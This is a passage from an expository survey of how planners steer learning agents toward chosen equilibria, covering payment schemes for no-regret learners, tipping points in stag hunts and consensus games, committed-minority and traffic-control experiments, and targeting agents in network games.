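Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to players known only to have no regret. The mediator knows the game and an upper limit R(T) on each player's regret after T rounds, where regret takes the payments into account. In each round, the mediator sets a payment rule for each player, the players act, and each receives its utility plus its payment. The mediator wants the average payment per round to approach zero and the share of rounds in which the players reach the target outcome to approach one. Only payments made count toward the average, so a large promised payment adds nothing to it if no player triggers it.

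A fixed total budget isn't enough to steer the players. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two players who must coordinate on A or B, where the mediator wants B. To make A unattractive in some round, the mediator has to offer more than one half in total for some other joint choice. The players can then make that choice, collect the money and go back to A. A budget of b allows this fewer than 2b times. After that, the players choose A for good, and because they departed from it so few times, their regret stays within the allowed 2√T.

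The proof shows only that no finite budget works against every no-regret learner. Its players do whatever defeats the mediator, which ordinary learners may not do. In the stag hunt, for example, two learners who have come to expect stag from each other will keep playing it without payment, so a finite budget can be enough when the planner knows how the agents learn.

A total payment that grows more slowly than T is enough. On top of the insurance, the mediator pays a small bonus a to each player that takes its target action.

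1. Taking the target action now pays at least a more than any other action, whatever the others do.
2. Every time a player departs from the target, it adds at least a to its regret. A player can therefore depart at most about R(T)/a times.
3. Each player receives a in the rounds in which it complies, plus an insurance payment of 1 when it complies and someone else departs. With n players, the average payment is at most about a + nR(T)/(aT).
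4. A larger bonus costs more in itself but reduces the number of insurance payments. The two costs balance when a is about √(nR(T)/T).

Many standard algorithms have regret of order √T. The average payment and the share of rounds away from the target then both fall at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so total payments grow no faster than T^(3/4).

These guarantees take effect slowly. For two players with R(T) = √T, the theorem limits the average payment after a million rounds to about 0.18, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants, so the actual payments may be much lower.

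The bonus is also unnecessary when each player would lose something by being the only one to deviate from the target. In the stag hunt, the planner can raise the promise from 2 to 2.1. Stag then beats hare by at least 0.1 whatever the other hunter does, so each hunter can choose hare only about R(T)/0.1 times, and the planner pays only on days when exactly one of them chooses hare. The total payment is of order √T, well below T^(3/4). The general scheme needs the bonus because it also has to cover equilibria where some player is indifferent between its target action and another.

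### When the mediator sees only part of the game

The insurance promise depends on knowing who complied. This is easy when all players act at once and everyone sees the result, but harder in a game played in stages, where an early move can end the game before some decisions come up. The table gives the rates Zhang and colleagues prove for different cases, assuming regret of order √T and ignoring constants that depend on the game.

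| Setting | Average payment and gap from the target | Largest payment in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Players act at the same time | T^(−1/4) | fixed |
| Game in stages, mediator sees full plans | T^(−1/4) | fixed |
| Game in stages, mediator sees only the moves made | T^(−1/8) | grows as T^(1/8) |
| Mediator sees full plans and finds the best equilibrium while steering | T^(−1/6) | fixed |

In the third case, Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed limit on single payments works for all games. Their example is a stag hunt with n players. Chance usually picks one player to choose alone, and that player gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), chance starts a joint hunt in which the players choose in turn, beginning with a random player. The hunt ends with 0 for everyone as soon as one player chooses hare, and each player gets 1 if all choose stag. Players choose without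 knowing which situation they are in.

Suppose all the players choose hare and the mediator wants to persuade one of them to switch to stag. It could pay her for choosing stag when she is asked to choose alone, but she is also asked to choose alone after everyone has switched, so those payments would never end. The only event that reveals another player's failure to switch is a joint hunt in which she goes first and chooses stag, and the next player chooses hare. This happens only 1/n as often as she is asked to choose alone. The payment must therefore exceed n/2 to make up for the 1/2 she loses each time she chooses stag alone. A mediator who sees only the moves made must be ready to make rare but very large payments.

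All these targets assign each player a single action. If a target requires players to randomize, payments alone can fail, and the mediator must also be able to send recommendations. The mediator also has to know the players' utilities, though later work on steering relaxes this assumption.

### Targets that are not equilibria

None of this lowers the cost of moving the three firms, whose market has only one equilibrium. At every other joint choice, at least one firm would gain by deviating even if all the others complied, so insuring it against their failure to comply doesn't help.

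The argument that gave the minimum of 0.2 applies to any game. If an agent at the target could gain g by switching actions, a planner who can only make payments must pay that agent at least g per round on average for as long as the target is to last. Yao and colleagues similarly point out that Zhang and colleagues' scheme can't hold players at a non-equilibrium outcome unless its total cost grows in proportion to T. Their own scheme avoids this limit because it can make the unwanted actions look worse than they are.

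Giving the planner control over information doesn't remove the need for constant payments either. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two players who each decide whether to invest. A player who invests receives z, plus y if the other invests too, where y is positive in good times and negative in bad times. A player who doesn't invest receives nothing. Only the planner knows whether times are good or bad, and it can both pay the players and send them a public signal. The paper proves that in some such games, no combination of signals and sublinear payments will bring the players to the planner's target.

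Suppose z is 0.2 and y is equally likely to be 0.2 (good times) or −1 (bad times). If both players always invest, each loses 0.2 per round on average and would do better to stay out, so the mediator must pay each of them at least 0.2 per round. If the mediator tells them the truth, the average payment rises to 0.4, because they need 0.8 to invest in bad times and nothing in good times. Signals can change the size of the payments here, but even the cheapest policy, keeping the players uninformed, costs 0.2 per player per round.

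Yorulmaz and colleagues also derive a payment, M, that guarantees success, and they describe it as a lower bound on the payments required. They make M large enough that investing is worthwhile even in bad times. In the example, M must exceed 0.8, which is four times the true minimum, so the condition is sufficient for their scheme but not necessary. The printed condition, M > z + y in bad times, seems to be missing a minus sign. As printed, it would allow a payment of zero in this example, but the players would not both keep investing without a payment.

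Their simulations don't test whether payments are necessary. In both, the signals carry no information and investing has a positive average payoff whatever the other player does, so the players would have learned to invest without being paid. The simulations do illustrate a separate result, that a round of signalling before the game starts can improve the guaranteed speed of convergence by a constant factor.

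### Choosing rewards from a short list

A planner may also be limited to a fixed set of payments, such as those tied to an employer's five performance grades or a tournament's wins, draws and losses. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies when a designer who must pick every reward from a finite list can still make a chosen joint action the only equilibrium.

The designer needs only a very short list of reward values. Two are enough if the designer can set each player's rewards separately. Each player gets the higher value for the target action and the lower value for any other action, so the target action is strictly best whatever the other players do. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer needs three values. A deviation by the first player must lower the first player's reward, and a deviation by the second must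 raise it, so the reward at the target has to lie strictly between two others. Han and colleagues also give algorithms that find the redesign with the smallest total change.

Their measure of cost is very different from that of Zhang and colleagues. The designer rewrites the whole table of rewards once, before play begins, and the cost is the sum of all the changes, including those to outcomes that never occur. In the stag hunt with the values 0, 2 and 3, the cheapest way to make stag strictly best for both hunters is to raise each hunter's reward for hunting stag alone from 0 to 3. This costs 6, although the designer pays nothing extra once both hunt stag. The designer can also lower rewards, in effect fining players, so it can hold them at an outcome that was not originally an equilibrium without paying them anything extra.

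Han and colleagues don't model learning or payments over time, and their designer can change every player's rewards. In the stag hunt, changing only one hunter's rewards is enough to win over both and would halve the cost to 3.

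## Tipping a group from a bad equilibrium to a good one

In the stag hunt, paying one hunter for a while was enough to move both hunters to the better equilibrium for good. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with these payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the agent choosing the row.

| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
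|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Gathering replaces hunting hare. A lone gatherer earns more than a lone hare hunter did, but an agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses the same amount as before.

### The price in each direction

If an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability q, hunting brings 5q on average and gathering brings 4q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 + 2q. Hunting is therefore better when q is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the earlier version.

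To get both agents hunting, a planner again has to pay one of them just over 2 a round, but only until the other expects her to hunt with probability above 2/3.

An attacker who wants to reverse the outcome has an easier job. When both agents hunt, an agent who switches to gathering loses only 1 a round, so the attacker can make her switch by offering just over 1 a round. Her partner is also easier to persuade, because he stops hunting once he thinks the probability that she will hunt is below 2/3.

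How long the payments last depends on how the agents form their expectations. Suppose the partner estimates q as the share of all past rounds in which the steered agent hunted. After 30 rounds of gathering, the steered agent must hunt for 61 rounds before that share passes 2/3, and the planner pays just over 122 in total. After 30 rounds of hunting, she must gather for 16 rounds to bring the share below 2/3, and the attacker pays just over 16 in total.

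Let a be what an agent loses by leaving the bad equilibrium alone, and b what it loses by leaving the good one alone. The partner's threshold is a/(a + b). After m rounds at the old equilibrium, the planner loses a per round for about m · a/b rounds, and the attacker loses b per round for about m · b/a rounds. The planner's total loss is therefore about (a/b)³ times the attacker's. Here a/b = 2, so the ratio is close to 8.

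These totals assume that the steered agent notices at once when her partner changes. If she instead judges him by his whole record, as he judges her, the steerer must keep adding to her reward, by less each round, until her own estimate crosses 2/3. The minimum total then rises to about 240 for the planner and 26 for the attacker. If both agents remember only the last round, the steerer needs to add to her reward for only two rounds in either direction.

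Game theorists describe the asymmetry in terms of risk dominance, a concept introduced by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for an agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either action. At even odds, hunting brings 2.5 and gathering brings 3, so gathering is risk-dominant even though both agents earn more when both hunt. Equivalently, a is larger than b. If a lone gatherer earned 1 instead of 4, b would be 4, hunting would be risk-dominant, and the attacker would have to pay more than the planner.

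Huang and colleagues note that learners typically end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their own example uses learners who gradually shift toward whichever action currently pays better. When the steps are very small, a little algebra gives the paths exactly: two learners who start by hunting with probabilities x and y end up hunting together only if

x² + xy + y² > x + y

About 74% of all starting pairs fail this test and lead to gathering. The formula also shows when a planner can stop. If the partner hunts with probability 0.4, the planner needs to raise the steered agent's probability only to about 0.88, and the pair will then move to hunting without further incentives. Huang and colleagues go further and train a steerer that doesn't know in advance how the agents learn.

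### When one agent is enough in a larger group

In a two-agent game, the steered agent is the only one her partner responds to, but in a group of ten she is one of nine agents that each of the others responds to. Suppose each agent plays the same stag hunt against all the others and earns the average. If only one of the other nine hunts, an agent is far below the 2/3 threshold for hunting. The planner must get seven agents to hunt before the other three follow, whereas an attacker who starts from the good equilibrium needs only four gatherers. If agents respond to the previous round, the planner pays seven agents just over 2 each, or just over 14 in total, and the attacker pays four agents just over 1 each. Both also pay a token amount in the second round.

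Steering one agent can be enough to tip a group when the other agents differ in how readily they follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the standard account, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a planner pays one agent to switch, and the other four have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent with a threshold of 1 switches next, which makes two, so the agent with a threshold of 2 follows, and so on until all five have switched. If the first of the four had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, nobody would follow, and the planner would have to pay two agents. The two groups are almost identical, and a planner who knew only the average threshold could not tell that paying one agent works in the first group but fails in the second.

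Such a chain can also reverse. When the planner stops paying, the steered agent sees that four others have switched. If that is enough for her, all five stay. If it isn't, she switches back, which leaves the agent with a threshold of 4 seeing only three others, so he switches back too, and the rest follow one by one. An attacker can cause the same reversal by paying the steered agent to switch back.

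Sometimes the steered agent changes what the others would gain as well as what they expect. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, mention travellers who share the cost of a van from the airport. Say there are ten travellers and two equally good vans, one costing 20 and the other 100. If everyone takes the expensive van, each pays 10, but a traveller who switched to the cheap one alone would pay 20. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though it costs the group five times as much as necessary.

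Suppose a planner pays one traveller just over 10 to take the cheap van. Each of the nine left in the expensive van now owes 11.1 but would owe only 10 by joining her, so one of them moves. Each move lowers the fare in the cheap van and raises it in the other, until all ten travellers are in the cheap van and pay 2 each. An attacker who wanted to move them back would have to put nine travellers in the expensive van before the tenth followed. The planner has the advantage here because the good equilibrium is also the safer choice. If the expensive van cost 50 instead of 100, the planner would have to move three travellers, because the gap between the vans would be too small for one traveller's move to make the others follow.

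### Advice that only some agents follow

Balcan, Blum and Mansour ask how large a share of a group must cooperate before the rest follow. Their planner runs something like a public information campaign.

1. The planner recommends an action to each agent.
2. Each agent independently decides, with probability α, to follow the advice for the time being.
3. The other agents settle on an equilibrium among themselves, taking the followers' actions as fixed. If there are several, the analysis assumes the worst.
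4. The campaign ends, and all the agents, followers included, act in their own interest until they reach an equilibrium of the original game.

The planner pays nothing because some agents are assumed to be receptive. The results therefore cover how many agents must change, but not how much it costs to change them.

In cost-sharing games, where agents choose routes through a network and split the cost of each link with its other users, any fixed fraction of followers helps. The worst equilibrium can cost n times as much as the optimum, where n is the number of agents. With a fraction α of followers, the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most of order (log n)/α times the optimum. If 100 agents use a link in the optimum and a tenth of them follow the advice, any other agent can join those ten and pay roughly ten times its optimal share. No agent settles for a higher cost, so the total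 cost in the third stage is at most of order 1/α times the optimum. After the campaign, every selfish move lowers a quantity called the potential, which is never below the total cost and never more than about log n times as large. The total cost can therefore rise by at most a factor of about log n.

With 1,000 agents and a tenth of them following, (log n)/α is about 69, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for the worst equilibrium. With a single follower, α is 1/n and the bound becomes n log n, which is worse than the worst equilibrium, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. One traveller was enough in the van example because the network had only two links and the numbers were favourable.

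In a consensus game, each agent in a network chooses red or blue and loses 1 for every neighbour with the other colour. Balcan and colleagues compare a bad equilibrium to two countries that use different units of measurement, neither of which wants to switch. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising* (2009), Balcan, Blum and Mansour proved that these games have a sharp threshold at α = 1/2, provided that every agent has many neighbours. If α is above 1/2, more than half of each agent's neighbours almost certainly follow the advice, so everyone adopts the recommended colour and keeps it. Below 1/2, some networks barely change. For example, if two tightly knit groups have opposite colours and few links between them, most of each agent's neighbours still have its original colour, so agents who followed the advice switch back when the campaign ends.

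The threshold is one half because the two colours are equally good. For agents who all play the stag hunt with their neighbours, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 2/3 for a planner and 1/3 for an attacker. These thresholds are consistent with the seven and four agents in the group of ten.

Having many neighbours matters because each agent's neighbourhood then resembles the whole group. If the network consists of small separate clusters, some will by chance contain no followers, and no α below 1 is enough. Choosing the followers deliberately helps, but the general guarantees remain modest. Balcan and colleagues show that in a consensus game, half the agents are always enough if each has an odd number of neighbours, and 23 out of 27 are enough in any network. These are upper bounds for the least favourable networks. In a network where everyone is connected only to one central agent, steering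 that agent is enough.

In some games, a planner must steer nearly every player to reach a good equilibrium. Suppose there are as many machines as jobs, and each job runs almost instantly on its own machine but takes an hour on any other. A job's owner cares only about the total running time on the machine it uses. If two jobs are on each other's machines, neither owner gains by moving alone to the right machine, because the other job is still there and takes an hour. A planner can therefore put all the other jobs on their own machines and still leave these two stuck. Balcan and colleagues prove that steering n − 2 of the n jobs can fail even if the planner chooses which ones, while steering n − 1 is always enough.

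Later work found more games where this kind of campaign works well. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) deals with problems such as which sensors in a network should stay on, when each sensor bears one cost for running and another for leaving nearby areas uncovered. Balcan and colleagues report that, for a broad class of these games, the campaign brings costs within a factor of order log n of the optimum.

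Agents may not want to follow advice that goes against their immediate interest, so the 2013 paper also considers agents who test it. In each round, an agent either follows the advice or plays a best response, with probabilities that it can adjust as it learns. In one version, every agent commits to one of the two after a trial period. In consensus games, this works better than the simple campaign, because the system quickly reaches a good state with high probability even when agents have few neighbours. In cost-sharing games, costs come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum if enough agents share each starting point and destination. Balcan and colleagues prove that without the advice, learners who react only to the costs they observe can't, in general, get much below n/log n times the optimum in any reasonable number of steps.

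### One agent that keeps moving

An agent under a steerer's control can keep changing its action. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour study agents who act arbitrarily while everyone else plays best responses, and find that one such agent can do a lot of damage.

Their scheduling example has two machines and two kinds of job, n of each. Every job takes 1/n of an hour on its proper machine and a full hour on the other. At first every job is on its proper machine, so each machine has an hour of work. The attacker controls one extra job that takes an hour on either machine. Putting it on the first machine slows that machine enough that the owner of an ordinary job moves it to the second, where it takes n times as long. The attacker then moves its own job to the second machine, which causes another owner to move a job to the first. Repeating this raises the load on the machines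 from about an hour to order n hours. The attack works even if the next ordinary job to move is chosen at random, though the two kinds of job then end up mixed across the machines instead of all changing places. If they do all change places, they stay there after the attacker leaves, because no owner gains by moving alone.

In the same kind of game with two machines, a planner's campaign can fail even when it moves nearly half the jobs. The contrast with the attacker partly reflects what each is allowed to do. The planner in that model moves its followers once and then waits, while the attacker reacts to every move. A planner that controlled one job and decided who moves next could reverse the damage by the attacker's method. It would keep its job on one machine until a misplaced job left for the correct one, then switch machines to push out a misplaced job there.

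Some of the damage in these examples is temporary. In a consensus game on a line of agents who are all red, one agent at the end can switch back and forth until the colours alternate all the way along. This relies on agents changing colour when they are indifferent, so a small penalty for switching would prevent it. The alternating pattern is also unstable because most agents would rather match their neighbours, and it breaks up once the rogue agent stops. Balcan and colleagues show that routing games where delays rise in proportion to traffic are much more robust. Costs in these games stay within a constant factor of their starting level on average, as long as agents move in random order and the rogue agents can't directly add much to the total cost.

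Small errors can have similar effects without any rogue agent. *Price of Uncertainty for Consensus Games* (2025) examines how much the group's cost can rise when agents may miscount their disagreeing neighbours by a factor of up to 1 + ε. An ε well below 1/n makes no difference, because the number of neighbours is always a whole number. Above that level, someone who controls what agents observe can influence the group without controlling or paying any of them.

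### Influencers in simulated populations

Sen and Airiau found that a small proportion of agents with a fixed convention could strongly influence which convention a large simulated population of selfish learners adopted, according to *Achieving Social Optimality with Influencer Agents* (Hao and Leung, 2012).

Hao and Leung's simulations seem to show that almost no steering is needed. They placed a few "influencer" agents in a population of 1,000. In each round, every agent chose whether to meet an influencer or an ordinary agent, and the pair played a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Without influencers, cooperation soon fell to zero. With two influencers, about 80% of outcomes were socially optimal, and with ten the population reached that level faster.

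The reason is that Hao and Leung added an option to the game that lets an agent hand its decision to its partner, who then chooses for both. Influencers given this power always choose mutual cooperation, while ordinary agents choose whatever is best for themselves. An ordinary agent soon learns that it earns 3 points by handing its decision to an influencer, compared with 1 for defecting against another ordinary agent. If 80% of outcomes are cooperative and nearly all of them involve an influencer, each of the two influencers decides about 400 games per round.

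This is closer to a central service than to a tipping point, because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, and ordinary agents would have no reason to keep cooperating if the influencers left. In a second game, where the best outcomes require the two partners to take opposite actions, ordinary agents reached one of those outcomes about 85% of the time on their own, and adding two influencers raised this to almost 100%. This game does have good equilibria, but Hao and Leung didn't test whether the improvement would last without the influencers.

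### One car among twenty

In experiments with drivers, volunteers and language models, the experimenters controlled the steered agents directly instead of paying them. The results show how other agents respond, but not what it would cost to persuade a self-interested agent to act the same way, which a planner also needs to know.

In the best-known test with vehicles, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*) had 21 or 22 cars follow one another around a single-lane circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened ahead. Within about three minutes of every start, a stop-and-go wave formed without any obstacle, because each driver's small corrections grew as they passed back through the line of cars.

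One car then tried to hold the average speed of the traffic instead of speeding up and braking with the car in front. It let a gap open when the car ahead accelerated and closed it when that car slowed. Stern and colleagues ran three versions. In the first, an automatic controller followed a target speed that an observer supplied. In the second, a trained human driver did the same using the speedometer. In the third, the controller estimated the average speed from the car's own last 38 seconds of driving. The table compares the traffic just after the wave appeared with the best interval under control.

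| | Automatic, speed supplied | Human driver, speed supplied | Automatic, speed estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

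One car in 21, less than 5% of the traffic, had a large effect on the other drivers. But the table reports only one run of each version, and picking the best interval makes the results look better. The first controller almost eliminated the wave at 7.5 metres per second, but at 8 the car was faster than the traffic around it and the wave came back. The estimated-speed version smoothed the traffic without increasing the flow. With only one lane, other drivers couldn't cut into the gap as they could on a motorway.

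Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tried the idea on a four-lane motorway near Nashville, as part of a test with 100 automated vehicles. They report that one vehicle driving differently in one lane reduced the oscillations over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. They measured this in ordinary traffic with a roadside system that tracked every vehicle on the stretch.

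Neither experiment tipped the traffic into a new equilibrium. In both ring-road runs where Stern and colleagues switched the control off, the wave returned. In the run with the human driver, the spread of speeds went back to 2.25 metres per second, almost the same as before. Smooth traffic at that density is unstable, so someone has to maintain it, just as a steerer has to maintain a shifted equilibrium in the Cournot market. This may not burden the driver much, though. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less braking, and the run with the human driver shows that a practised driver can do it by following a simple instruction.

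### Bots and committed minorities

Groups of people can get stuck in much the same way as learning algorithms. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player had to choose a colour different from those of all their neighbours, and the group succeeded when every player had done so. A group can reach a point where clashes remain and a solution exists, but no player can reduce the number of clashes they face by changing colour.

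In some networks, three of the 20 players were bots. The most useful bots sat in central positions and chose a colour at random about 10% of the time, which cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. An occasional mistake by a bot can lead a neighbour to change a choice that looked best but blocked the whole group. The benefit spread to people who weren't connected to a bot. The bots made it harder for the group to stay stuck without steering it toward a particular outcome. This is useful to a planner who can recognize a bad equilibrium but doesn't know the best one.

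Damon Centola and colleagues tested a more direct kind of steering in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Online groups of 20 to 30 people met in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money when they matched. After a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters began to insist on a different one. They generally changed the convention if they made up at least about 25% of the group, and failed if they were fewer.

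A quarter is well below the threshold of one half in the consensus games, even though both names were equally good. One likely reason is that people judged by a few recent encounters instead of many neighbours. Suppose everyone in a large population uses whichever name most of their last five partners used, except for a committed 25% who always use the new one. By chance, about 10% of the others will have met mostly committed people and will switch. That raises the new name's share to 33%, which makes others more likely to switch, and the share rises to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. With a committed 15%, the same process stalls at about 20%. Chance favours the new name because the committed people never switch to the old one.

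Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli applied the naming game to language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Their agents developed shared names without central instruction, and a committed minority could overturn an established name once it was large enough. The size needed depended on the model and on which name the group already used, because the models were biased towards some names. For a planner, this means a threshold measured with one model may be badly wrong for another, and switching a group from one name to another can be much easier than switching it back.

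## Which agent to choose and what the steerer must know

The three firms in the Cournot market are identical, so it makes no difference which one a steerer picks. In most groups, though, the agents differ in how strongly the others respond to them, so the effect of an incentive may depend heavily on which agent receives it.

For small shifts, a steerer can compare agents using the displacement formula. The k-th column of the inverse Hessian, scaled by agent k's own second derivative, gives every agent's move per unit of shift at agent k. Agent k's leverage is the sum of these moves, weighted if the steerer cares more about some agents than others. A single system of n linear equations gives the leverage of all n agents.

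### A centre and three leaves

Leverage is easiest to see in a linear-quadratic network game. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, give agent i the utility

aᵢ · (bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − aᵢ²/2

Here aᵢ is the agent's activity, such as effort or investment, bᵢ is its standalone return, and gᵢⱼ is the strength of its link with agent j. Actions are complements if β is positive and substitutes if it is negative. (The utility may also include a term that depends only on what the others do, which doesn't affect agent i's choice.) The best response is bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ, so at equilibrium

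a\* = (I − βG)⁻¹ b

where G is the table of link strengths and I is the identity matrix. Adding 1 to bₖ changes behaviour in the same way as a utility shift that raises agent k's best response by 1. Agent k's leverage over total activity is therefore the sum of the k-th column of (I − βG)⁻¹.

In a star network with three leaves, the central agent is linked to every leaf, and the leaves are not linked to each other. If each link has a strength of 0.3, an agent adds 0.3 to its activity for every unit a neighbour adds. When a steerer pushes the centre up by 1, each leaf adds 0.3, and the centre responds to them by adding another 0.27. Each further round of responses is 0.27 times the size of the last, so the centre ends up 1/(1 − 0.27) = 1.37 higher and each leaf 0.41 higher. A push at one leaf reaches the other leaves only through the centre, at about an eighth of its strength. The table also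 covers substitutes, where an agent cuts its activity by 0.3 for every unit a neighbour adds.

| Push of 1 | Centre | Pushed leaf | Each other leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, at the centre | 1.37 | – | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| Complements, at a leaf | 0.41 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 1.78 |
| Substitutes, at the centre | 1.37 | – | −0.41 | 0.14 |
| Substitutes, at a leaf | −0.41 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

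With complements, the centre has about one and a half times the leverage of a leaf, but with substitutes, a leaf has seven times the leverage of the centre, because the three leaves together cut back by almost as much as the centre adds. If each leaf cut back by more than a third of a unit for every unit the centre adds, instead of 0.3, pushing the centre up would lower the total.

In a network with complements, a steerer can sometimes infer an agent's leverage from its activity. If every agent in the star has a standalone return of 1, equilibrium activity is 2.60 for the centre and 1.78 for each leaf, which equals their leverage. Economists call this number Bonacich centrality. The match depends on links being equally strong in both directions. An agent that imitates everyone but that nobody watches may be very active without influencing the others.

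### The key player

Coralio Ballester, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou asked a related question in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (2006): which agent's removal would reduce total activity the most? One application is crime, where the police may want to know whose arrest would reduce it most. If all standalone returns are 1, removing agent i lowers the total by

cᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

where cᵢ is the agent's Bonacich centrality and mᵢᵢ is its own diagonal entry in (I − βG)⁻¹. In the star with complements, this gives 2.60²/1.37 = 4.95 for the centre and 2.82 for a leaf. The figure for the centre is easy to check. Without the centre, the leaves have nobody to respond to and fall back to 1 each, so total activity drops from 7.95 to 3.

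The best agent to push and the most damaging one to remove are not always the same. In an example from that paper, there are two groups of five agents, each agent is linked to everyone else in its group, and an eleventh agent connects the groups through two members of each. With a link strength of 0.2, a push of 1 at the connecting agent raises the total by 8.3, and the same push at one of its four neighbours raises it by 9.2. But removing the connecting agent lowers the total by 41.7, slightly more than the 40.3 from removing one of those neighbours.

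When actions are complements, the best agent to subsidise will often be the one most in need of protection. An attacker who lowers the centre's best response by 1 reduces the total by 2.60, the same amount a planner would add by raising it by 1. A planner who works out where a subsidy does the most good therefore also knows where an attack would do the most harm, as does anyone who obtains the analysis.

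With substitutes, planners and attackers may prefer different agents. A planner who wants more total activity would choose a leaf. An attacker who only wants to move the group as far as possible from its equilibrium would choose the centre, because a push of 1 there moves the group by a distance of 1.54, compared with 1.21 at a leaf.

### When to pay more than one agent

Steering one agent alone can be expensive even when that agent has high leverage. In this game, an agent that holds its activity s units above its true best response loses s²/2 per round, so a planner must pay it at least that much per round in the long run. The table shows the cost of raising total activity by 2.60 in the star with complements.

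| Agents paid | Push | Minimum payment per round |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| Centre | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All three leaves | 0.49 each | 0.36 |
| All four agents | 0.42 at the centre, 0.28 at each leaf | 0.21 |

As in the Cournot market, the cost rises with the square of the push, which favours several small pushes over one large one. The cheapest plan pushes every agent in proportion to its Bonacich centrality. Galeotti and colleagues show that if the cost rose only in proportion to the push, the planner would do best to steer a single agent. They also explain that the cost of payments might rise with the square if each point in the network stands for a population, because the planner first pays the people closest to switching and each further person costs more.

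Most of the paper concerns a planner who wants to maximize the sum of utilities, not total activity. If agents affect each other only through the returns on their own activity, each agent's utility at equilibrium is half the square of its activity. A given increase in activity then adds more utility when the agent is already very active, so the best single agent to target may not be the most central one. In the star with complements, suppose one leaf has a standalone return of 10 and the other agents have 1. Raising that leaf's standalone return by 1 increases the sum of utilities by 17.4, compared with 17.1 for the same change at the centre, although the change at the centre still increases total activity more.

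With a large budget and quadratic costs, the best plan depends almost entirely on the network. When agents' actions are complements, the planner pushes all agents in the same direction, and in the star it pushes the centre about 1.7 times as hard as each leaf. When actions are substitutes, it pushes neighbours in opposite directions, because neighbours who are both pushed up discourage each other. How large the budget must be also depends on the network. If two tight communities have few links between them, two patterns of pushes work almost equally well, so the agents' initial returns matter until the budget is very large.

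### What the steerer has to know

The steerer needs to know the steered agent's utility function to apply a hidden utility shift, since each false report is the difference between two values of that function. It also needs the Hessian of the whole game, which has n² entries, to predict where the group will go. A planner who openly pays a bonus per unit of activity doesn't need the agent's utility function, but still needs the Hessian to predict the bonus's effect.

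A planner who is wrong about the Hessian can choose the wrong agent. If the planner believes the agents in the star are complements, they would pay the centre and expect total activity to rise by 2.60 for each unit of push. If the agents are actually substitutes, total activity rises by only 0.14, and paying any leaf would have raised it far more.

A planner can sometimes manage with less detailed knowledge. Galeotti and colleagues consider one who knows the network but knows only the average of each agent's standalone return. If the planner can add a fixed amount to each return, the best amounts are the same as if the averages were the true values. A planner can also measure a column of the inverse Hessian by pushing one agent slightly, waiting for the group to settle and recording how far everyone moves. This requires one experiment for each candidate agent, and each experiment may take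 a long time if the learners are noisy.

### Learning what agents want by paying them

A steerer cannot measure how much a no-regret learner prefers action A to action B by varying a payment for B until the learner switches. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The learner should switch when the payment exceeds the amount by which it prefers A, but earlier payments still influence its choices. A learner that has so far done much better than any fixed action can also behave in any way for many rounds and still have low regret.

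The steerer can measure an agent's utilities by playing a game against it. The steerer keeps adjusting its payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent chooses actions to maximize it. At equilibrium, the payments exactly offset the differences in utility between the agent's actions and leave it indifferent, so the average payments reveal its utilities with the sign reversed. With several agents, the steerer uses signals to separate the measurements. Learning every utility to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in the number of joint actions. The total payment is of the same order as the number of rounds.

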